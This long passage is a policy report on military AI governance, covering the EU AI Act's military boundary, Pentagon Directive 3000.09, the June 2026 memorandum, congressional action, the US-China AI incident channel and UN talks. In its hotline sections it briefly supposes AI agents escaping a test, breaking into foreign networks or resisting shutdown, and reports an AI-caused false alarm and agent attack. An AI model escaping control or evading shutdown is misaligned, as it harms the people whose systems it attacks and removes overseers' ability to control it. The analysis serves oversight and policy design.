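Under Recital 24, the AI Act covers a military system used for a non-military purpose, even temporarily. If an army lends its drone-surveillance software to the police for a football tournament, the police must ensure it complies. The Act also covers products sold for both civilian and military purposes, but it does not cover an army's use of a civilian product. The army still benefits from any testing the provider did for civilian customers, but it has none of the Act's duties on human oversight or complaints.

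The boundary is hardest to find in police work. A terrorist plot may concern both public security, which the Act covers, and national security, which it doesn't. According to the same article, probably no one can separate the two reliably. An interior ministry that wants fewer restrictions therefore has a reason to describe its purpose as national security.

In *When the Guardrails Come Off* (2026), Ryan argues that the boundary between civilian and military AI in American practice is contractual and political rather than technical, and that contracts "can change overnight".

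### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced it in January 2023 and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers of these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive does not define "appropriate", so an officer might satisfy it by choosing the area and the hours in which a weapon searches for targets on its own.

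All weapons go through testing, but the Department of Defense says autonomous ones also need a review by senior officials before development and again before deployment. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including human-supervised ones that defend a ship or base against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version of the policy, told reporters that it does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

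President Trump ordered an update by 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in June that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what he would do if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

The directive's largest gap is software that only recommends targets. If a model ranks fifty buildings and an officer approves each strike, the directive does not treat the model as an autonomous weapon, even if the officer has little time to disagree. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, and that the update should tighten the definitions.

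Military planners already expect the human role to shrink. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new doctrine describes possible systems in which AI, rather than a human as at present, starts an action and a human monitors it. In the doctrine, the Pentagon acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

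### Legal reviews and internal guidelines

Most countries have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them to check whether a new weapon would violate international law. The United States never ratified it, but Pentagon lawyers have done similar reviews since 1974. They examine whether a weapon causes needless suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target, and whether a treaty bans it. The reviews are usually not public.

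A legal review works best for a weapon that behaves the same way every time. An AI model can behave differently after an update or in a place its testers never considered, so lawyers would need to repeat the review after important changes. But the Pentagon is pushing for speed. Its guidance on counter-drone weapons asks for legal reviews generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Ten days may be enough for a radio jammer similar to one already reviewed, but probably not for software that identifies drones. These details may have changed, because Hegseth reissued recent counter-drone guidance in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

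The Pentagon also has six tenets of "responsible AI", set out in a 2021 memo. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. However, the office that helps staff apply the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest, which is a problem for all the Pentagon's AI projects.

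### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, is the broadest current order on AI in defence and intelligence. It directs agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. It also calls for the update of Directive 3000.09, a classified annex, and a policy on AI in national security systems that should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate".

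The memorandum forbids agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, because existing law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC complains of "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Trump also rescinded President Biden's memorandum on the same subject and its guidance, which listed forbidden uses. For example, agencies could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the AI had been rigorously tested and was overseen by trained staff. The new memorandum requires testing in general terms but has no such list. Like most presidential orders, it gives nobody a right to sue.

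The memorandum is stricter with suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's general principles to become contract requirements.

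### What Congress has added

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so it is the easiest law for members to attach military AI rules to. So far they have mainly used it to demand information. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when officials waive the directive. It also requires the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common method for assessing AI models.

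The act for 2027 could go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version with rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

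None of this is law yet. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) noted on 17 November that the House and Senate still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, and called the bill's future uncertain. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be settled together with the disputed defence budget. If the bill lapses on 3 January, the new Congress will have to start again. Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), has already called for investigations of military AI.

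The Pentagon may set up its Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for Congress to legislate. Hegseth announced the command in September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together, and the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the project's leaders as writing that if legislation does not come, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

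### Two layers of rules

A law could regulate the model and its uses separately. A public evaluator such as CAISI would test each frontier model, whoever wanted to buy it, for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and general faults such as a tendency to invent facts. Each kind of use would have its own rules and supervisor. A hospital and an air force using the same model would encounter many of the same faults, because these come from its training, but their uses have little else in common.

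A single Department of Homeland Security directive covers both the department's ordinary software and its national security systems. It forbids officials to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches or the denial of benefits. However, MeriTalk reports that a recent revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on particular uses, as long as the exception is consistent with other law and government-wide policy. One rule can therefore cover both uses, but it needs safeguards against being waived by the officials it restrains.

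OpenAI has proposed a fairly simple way to enforce the first layer by banning the government from buying unevaluated frontier models. Congress could pass this ban more easily than a licensing requirement for the whole market, because Congress controls agency spending and developers could still sell unevaluated models to private customers. But the Pentagon can download open-weight models without buying them, and the June memorandum lets agencies develop AI themselves. Banning government use of unevaluated frontier models would close both gaps. The evaluator would also have to decide when a customised version counts as a new model, since further training on military data can weaken a model's safeguards.

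For the second layer, Congress would have to set limits on surveillance and lethal force. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that the Pentagon could rescind Directive 3000.09 at any time. If Congress put the directive's requirement of "appropriate" human judgement into a statute, the Pentagon could not drop it on its own, though Congress would need to define "appropriate". Forethought also suggests requiring several people to authorise some uses of autonomous weapons, and limiting how much autonomous force one person can command. On surveillance, the House voted 219–199 in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the bill never became law.

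Secret programmes would report to a committee with security-cleared members and staff, like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. But a duty to report doesn't guarantee a useful report. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing* describes a classified 2026 briefing on defence strategy that the law required. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said afterward that the Pentagon owed senators a report and "we did not get the report", although another Republican found the briefing constructive. Congress can respond by withholding money. The defence act for 2026 held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats.

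Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, can examine individual cases because they have access to classified records. Reed and two other senators asked for such investigations in September. They cited public reports that a targeting platform had used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, Iran, and that false information from an AI system had led to an aborted operation in the Pacific. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure. Inspectors are not fully independent. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, and the defence secretary can stop an inquiry on national-security grounds if he tells Congress. Forethought therefore recommends giving the GAO, which answers to Congress, more capacity to audit AI in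 national security, and requiring agencies to keep comprehensive logs for auditors to check.

Civilians would also need a way to complain without first proving that an AI system had affected them, because the evidence would usually be secret. In Britain, anyone who believes that the intelligence services have watched them unlawfully can apply to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, whose judges can examine secret evidence in closed session. A similar body could hear complaints about surveillance with AI. It would be much less help to a family abroad whose house an American missile had destroyed, since they may not know which country fired it. In such cases, the military would have to investigate reported deaths without waiting for a complaint.

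### A hospital, a police force and a targeting cell

Suppose one frontier model reads thousands of records and ranks what deserves attention first. A hospital uses it to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see next. A police force uses it to rank suspects in a series of burglaries. A targeting cell, the officers who choose what to strike, uses it to rank buildings.

| User | EU law now | US law now | Second layer of the design |
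|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Emergency triage is high-risk, but those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest | Medical-device law may apply; the White House rules apply only to federal hospitals, such as those for veterans | A trial on the hospital's own patients; staff can overrule the ranking; patients can ask for a review |
| Police force | A ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile; most other ranking of suspects is high-risk | The Constitution and state or city law; the White House rules for federal police | No search or arrest on the ranking alone; disclosure to defence lawyers; a regulator for complaints |
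| Targeting cell | Outside the AI Act; national law and the law of war apply | The law of war, military doctrine and the June memorandum; no senior review while an officer decides | Tests on realistic missions; current map data; a named officer approves each strike; logs for the inspector general |

European law already requires a version of the first layer: the developer must test the model for systemic risks before selling it to any of the three. In the United States, this testing is still voluntary. Under the two-layer design, one evaluation would come before all three uses. If the evaluator found that the model invented details when records were incomplete, the doctor, the detective and the targeting officer would all know before relying on the ranking.

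The first layer can't find every fault, though. Bloomberg reports that a strike on a school in Minab, next to a naval base, killed an estimated 120 children. If the reports are right, the error came from old map data, and a test of the model alone would have missed it. Only a rule for the targeting cell could require someone to check the map's age.

The design would change European practice most in policing, because a ministry could no longer avoid the first layer by describing an investigation as national security. The choice of rules in the second layer would still matter, because a model that passes every general test can still repeat the bias in a police force's own records. Statewatch's *Cop out* warns that AI may give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity and fairness".

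### Speed, secrecy and vetoes

The most serious objection is that more rules would slow the military down while its rivals move ahead. Grimm argues for speed in *Getting frontier access*, which urges European governments to adopt American frontier models. He claims that in war and hacking, even a small, lasting advantage eventually favours the stronger side. The 30-day deployment rule and the June memorandum rest on similar reasoning.

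A single evaluation could save time if it replaced some of the separate tests that each agency now runs, and the evaluator could start during the 30 days of early access that the executive order of 2 June allows. The projects in the GAO survey also seemed to need expert help more than exemption from rules, since officials said that more access to people who knew the guidelines would help. But any queue at CAISI would delay the Pentagon too, so the law would need a short emergency waiver. The memorandum lets agencies keep working with an otherwise excluded supplier for up to a year, which would be too long for an unevaluated model because it would cover most of the time before a better one replaced it.

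Secrecy is easier to handle in the first layer than in the second. Tests of a model that anyone can buy reveal nothing about a particular operation, although the evaluator would have to withhold details of weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Rules for the targeting cell would involve classified information. Ryan proposes that independent technical reviewers with security clearances check whether safeguards work in classified systems. Giving more people access adds some risk of a leak, but the military already accepts that risk when it clears its AI suppliers' engineers.

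These rules would make companies less likely to veto military decisions, because limits in a statute apply to every supplier and leave a company less reason to write its own. Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic vs. the U.S. "Department of War"* (2026) proposes five minimum clauses for all suppliers, including compulsory logs and a ban on mass domestic surveillance, so that companies do not hold a veto over defence policy. The Pentagon could keep its clause against remote shutdown and, on matters the statute did not cover, its demand for "any lawful use".

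A developer could still keep its model from the military by refusing to have it evaluated. But a company can already do this by refusing to sell, and the Pentagon found a replacement for Anthropic within hours. If only one company had a model that the military badly needed, Congress could require that model to be evaluated.

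## The AI dialogue between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China would weaken a common argument against limits on American AI, which is that China would not accept the same limits. Since November 2024 the two countries' leaders have agreed, though not by treaty, on a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue with a channel for AI incidents, and, according to one American official, a rule about humans in military decisions.

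### One sentence about nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. On 16 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this point in closely matching words in their summaries of the meeting.

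The Lima sentence required little of either side. In 2022 the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. If an AI system had his job and wrongly reported to a president with ten minutes to decide that the missiles were real, the Lima sentence would still be satisfied, because a human would control the decision.

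Even so, the agreement came after nuclear talks had stopped. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the two governments last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and that China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Biden left office nine weeks after the Lima meeting. President Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026, and China then confirmed plans for a formal dialogue. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), both governments were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI. Liu's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* (2026) calls the summit's wider result a "mutually useful ambiguity" because both sides claimed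 to have achieved stability but meant different things by it.

The American and Chinese texts from Xi's visit to Washington in September are much closer to each other. Both the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents. The next exchange would take place "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

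The two sides also use different names for the technology. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry replied that it respects the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), but the Chinese list still refers to AI. The difference would matter only if Washington came to reserve "super intelligence" for the most capable systems, because the two sides would then disagree about which incidents to report.

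It is unclear whether the dialogue met separately in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Korea Times had understood the "next exchange" to be the leaders' own meeting. If that is right, the presidents had to divide their time between AI, trade, drugs, fraud and Taiwan.

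### What Bessent told CNBC

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later said that no major operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

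These are different rules. A rule that humans must take part in every military decision would ban a ship's guns from firing automatically at an incoming missile, even under human supervision, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows. A rule covering only major operations would still allow this, but somebody would have to define "major". The word "involved" is also vague, since it arguably covers somebody who only monitors an action that AI has started, as the Pentagon's targeting doctrine envisages.

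No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which Global Times (2026) took from the state news agency, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control but did not mention military decisions. The same day, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration that promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

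| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Bessent's interview: humans take part in military decisions, and AI is not autonomous in major actions | AI stays under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

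Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the White House did not reply to The Epoch Times's request for more information before publication. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The details therefore come from a single official, the Treasury secretary, who has no authority over the armed forces.

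Congress may not learn much more than the public. Since 2023 a US statute has required the State Department to send Congress the texts of significant non-binding arrangements with other governments. But the statute exempts arrangements made under the authority of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, and it may not cover unwritten understandings.

### How Washington and Moscow built a hotline

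The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Berkowitz also noted that some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The history of that line, which was never a telephone, shows what an AI channel would need.

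During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum to set up a direct line. Its annex specified the teleprinters at each end, a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link through Tangier. Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour. They sent text because translators are less likely to make mistakes with a written message than with angry speech.

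A 1971 agreement required each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The hotline had already proved useful for less extreme events. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying toward the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

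An AI channel would need duty officers on both sides who are available at all hours, understand AI and can reach their leaders. It would also need a definition of an incident. Americans have not agreed on one, and the House draft and Anthropic's plan differ on when a loss of control counts. A narrow list might be enough to start with, covering cases such as an AI system that breaks into computers in the other country or one that its developer cannot shut down.

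The Cold War agreements required each side to deliver messages and report certain accidents, but they set no deadline for a reply. A deadline would be valuable for AI incidents. For example, an AI agent might escape from an American company's test and break into the network of a Chinese electricity company. Chinese officials would ask whether this was an accident or an American attack, and if Washington took two days to reply, they might assume it was an attack and retaliate. The rules could require each government to acknowledge a question within an hour and give a first account within a day, even if it could say only that it did not yet know what had happened. The two sides could rehearse such cases every few months.

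However, the US government can pass on only what it knows. No federal statute requires an AI company to report an escaped agent, and the European Commission's experience suggests that the company may not know of the escape. A hotline between governments therefore depends on reporting rules and monitoring inside each country.

A government that had ordered a cyberattack could also falsely blame a runaway agent, and investigators might be unable to disprove this claim. The channel would help most with real accidents, where the responsible side has a reason to explain itself quickly and can hand over logs or help stop the agent.

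### Why existing channels go quiet

American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea and in the air under a 1998 agreement. China suspended these meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The meetings resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Because Beijing has suspended military contacts in protest, they have been least reliable when relations were worst.

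Contacts between the two militaries are currently better. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Beijing disclosed this plan, but progress has since been slow because officials in Washington disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

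Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The easiest way to start would be to add AI to the agenda of the military groups, whose members already know each other, but the AI talks would then probably stop whenever the military talks did. A separate civilian channel would take longer to set up but might survive the next dispute over Taiwan, since both governments would still want to know about an escaped AI agent.

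### Chips and the rule of 16 November

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to slow China's military use of AI. In December 2025 Trump loosened the policy and let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Bessent says the H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. AsiaOne reports that few Chinese orders have arrived and that Bessent attributes this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind.

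On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company that could not import a chip might still rent time on one in a data centre in a third country and train a model remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rule. He Weiwen, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to address the problems it had introduced.

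The timing shows how differently the two governments understand cooperation. In September Xi had asked that the two countries draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit*. American export controls guard against China. Bessent sees no contradiction, because he thinks the two countries can compete over models and chips while agreeing on military safety.

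The controls could help or hurt a later agreement. Washington could offer to relax them in exchange for limits on dangerous systems. But the controls also give China a reason to refuse those limits, which might keep it permanently in second place. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators already argue that more curbs will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Once China can make enough good chips itself, the controls will give Washington much less leverage. Bessent has also acknowledged differences between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, so Chinese negotiators cannot be sure that a concession from one would bind the other.

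### Copying and competition

American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders cannot check the account records behind this claim. Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda in September, but the eight outcomes China published do not mention it in connection with AI.

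The dispute makes it harder to compare tests. If an American laboratory explained in detail how it found a weakness in a model's safeguards, a Chinese developer could use that account to repair its own model or to get around the safeguards on Claude. The two sides could still share general methods and the results of tests on models that anyone can download.

Politicians on both sides make cooperation look like weakness. Trump said after Shenzhen, "Whoever wins SI wins." He accepted "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd. Before the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper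 hand.

Bessent told CNBC that every AI-based attack comes from "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. The first claim is false, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July. It is still politically useful because it presents a safety problem as a reason to develop models faster.

The agreements so far have avoided this competition. Keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons, for example, does not delay anyone's next model. A limit on training would slow both countries' development, and each would fear that the other was cheating. That fear is harder to resolve for AI than for missiles because inspectors cannot use satellite images to see a model being trained.

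### Military secrecy

The same fear applies to the understanding on military decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. The Pentagon has a similar aim. Human approval slows decisions, so each side has a reason to remove it if it suspects the other already has.

Neither army will let the other examine its command software. Even if one did, a programmer could later switch off the step that requires an officer's approval without visibly changing the weapon. Liao thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless someone specifies which decisions humans must make. He also says experts lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. In the dialogue, the two countries could work on both problems without revealing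 secret systems. For example, their officers might discuss an invented case in which software mistakes a fishing fleet for an invasion force.

### What the June directive meant for allies

Export controls on chips mainly target rivals. In June 2026 a US directive went further and cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Foreign customers' governments had no vote on the decision, and a contract with Anthropic could not protect those customers, since the company has to obey American law.

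The White House understands the danger of such dependence for its own forces, as its national-security memorandum of the same month showed. An allied defence ministry that rents an American model can demand the same protection against a shutdown from the supplier, but not from Washington. This is a strong objection to Grimm's advice that European governments adopt American frontier models quickly.

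An ally can reduce the risk by buying from a domestic developer, such as Mistral AI in France, although that may mean a weaker model. It can also run a downloaded model on its own computers, or write its software to work with several suppliers. China has an interest in offering another alternative, and Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. An American order meant to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands could therefore push some countries toward Chinese models.

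Allies also have no part in the dialogue between Washington and Beijing. An escaped agent could also break into a bank in Seoul or a hospital in Berlin, so the two governments would eventually need a way to pass warnings on to allies.

### A first step or an empty promise

Sceptics can point to how little the summits produced. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes Xi's September visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". The sociologist Junmin Wang, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, calls the May summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

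An earlier agreement with China supports the sceptics. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. They also set up a regular dialogue and a hotline for cybercrime cases. American security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a time, though the decline had begun before the agreement. In 2018 a senior National Security Agency official said China was well beyond the agreement's bounds. The promise may have changed China's behaviour for a year or two, but the dialogue could not preserve that change when relations worsened.

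The more hopeful reading is that small agreements teach governments how to make larger ones. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline memorandum of 1963. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. But the Arms Control Association notes that five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated this statement in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. In the 1960s and 1980s, both sides also wanted to avoid the cost or danger of continuing as before, and it is not clear that Trump and Xi feel the same way about AI.

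The incident channel has a better chance of working than the understanding on military decisions. It doesn't require either side to slow down or reveal its weapons, and either side could send a test message and learn within minutes whether anyone answers. The understanding doesn't constrain either government until the two write down which decisions it covers.

### Before the Miami summit

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade is likely to take up much of their time. They still have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The two sides also extended their trade truce by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the extended truce runs out around 10 January 2027.

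The diplomatic mood is fairly good. According to The Korea Times, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States seeks "strategic stability" and is not trying to strangle China, though it insists on a favourable balance of power in Asia. The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to write an action plan for their relationship, and the plan could include the AI channel.

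So far the AI agreements depend heavily on the two leaders. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could ignore an understanding stated only in an interview. Xi could suspend the dialogue over the next arms sale to Taiwan. A written text would not stop either of them, but it would give officials instructions to follow and let Congress see what the president had promised. It could be as short as the 1963 memorandum that created the hotline, which took up only a few pages, including its technical annex.

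## United Nations talks on civilian AI and on autonomous weapons

Countries outside the dialogue between Washington and Beijing can still raise AI at the United Nations, where all 193 member states have a seat. Like many national laws, the UN separates civilian from military AI. A scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments deal with civilian AI, while the talks on autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 convention that fewer states have joined. At the civilian meeting in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged that AI "does not respect that line" between civilian and military uses, because the same models and chips were already on the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

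### Forty experts and 170 countries

The General Assembly, where each state has one vote, set up both civilian bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel publishes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects, based on existing research, but it cannot make a company give it access to a model or answer its questions. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the European Code of Practice, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

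In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments to the panel and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to Newsday. The American delegate called the panel and the meeting of governments a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it suspected that the Russian nominee, who it said manages a state-owned bank, had a conflict of interest. The American objection did not stop the panel's work, but it could limit what the members learn, since most frontier developers are American and disclose little about their newest models.

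The panel finished a preliminary report in three months. The report warned that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing abilities, and was published a week before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 4,000 people from 170 countries attended the Dialogue, which produced general calls for inclusive governance, wider access to the technology and respect for human rights, but no verifiable commitments. A second meeting will follow in New York in 2027.

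People and organisations sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue. Governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and trained staff, while most other groups put safety first, according to the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). So even if the UN could impose strict limits on frontier models, most governments might not vote for them. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" and advised governments not to wait for it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

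### Who signed in Spain

The United States and China treated civilian and military AI differently at two summits in February 2026. In New Delhi, they joined 84 other countries in calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Two weeks earlier, in A Coruña, Spain, both had declined to sign a declaration on military AI. Neither text was binding. The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, while the A Coruña declaration listed 20 points, including human oversight of weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

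The A Coruña meeting was the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Support for the summits' declarations has fallen.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
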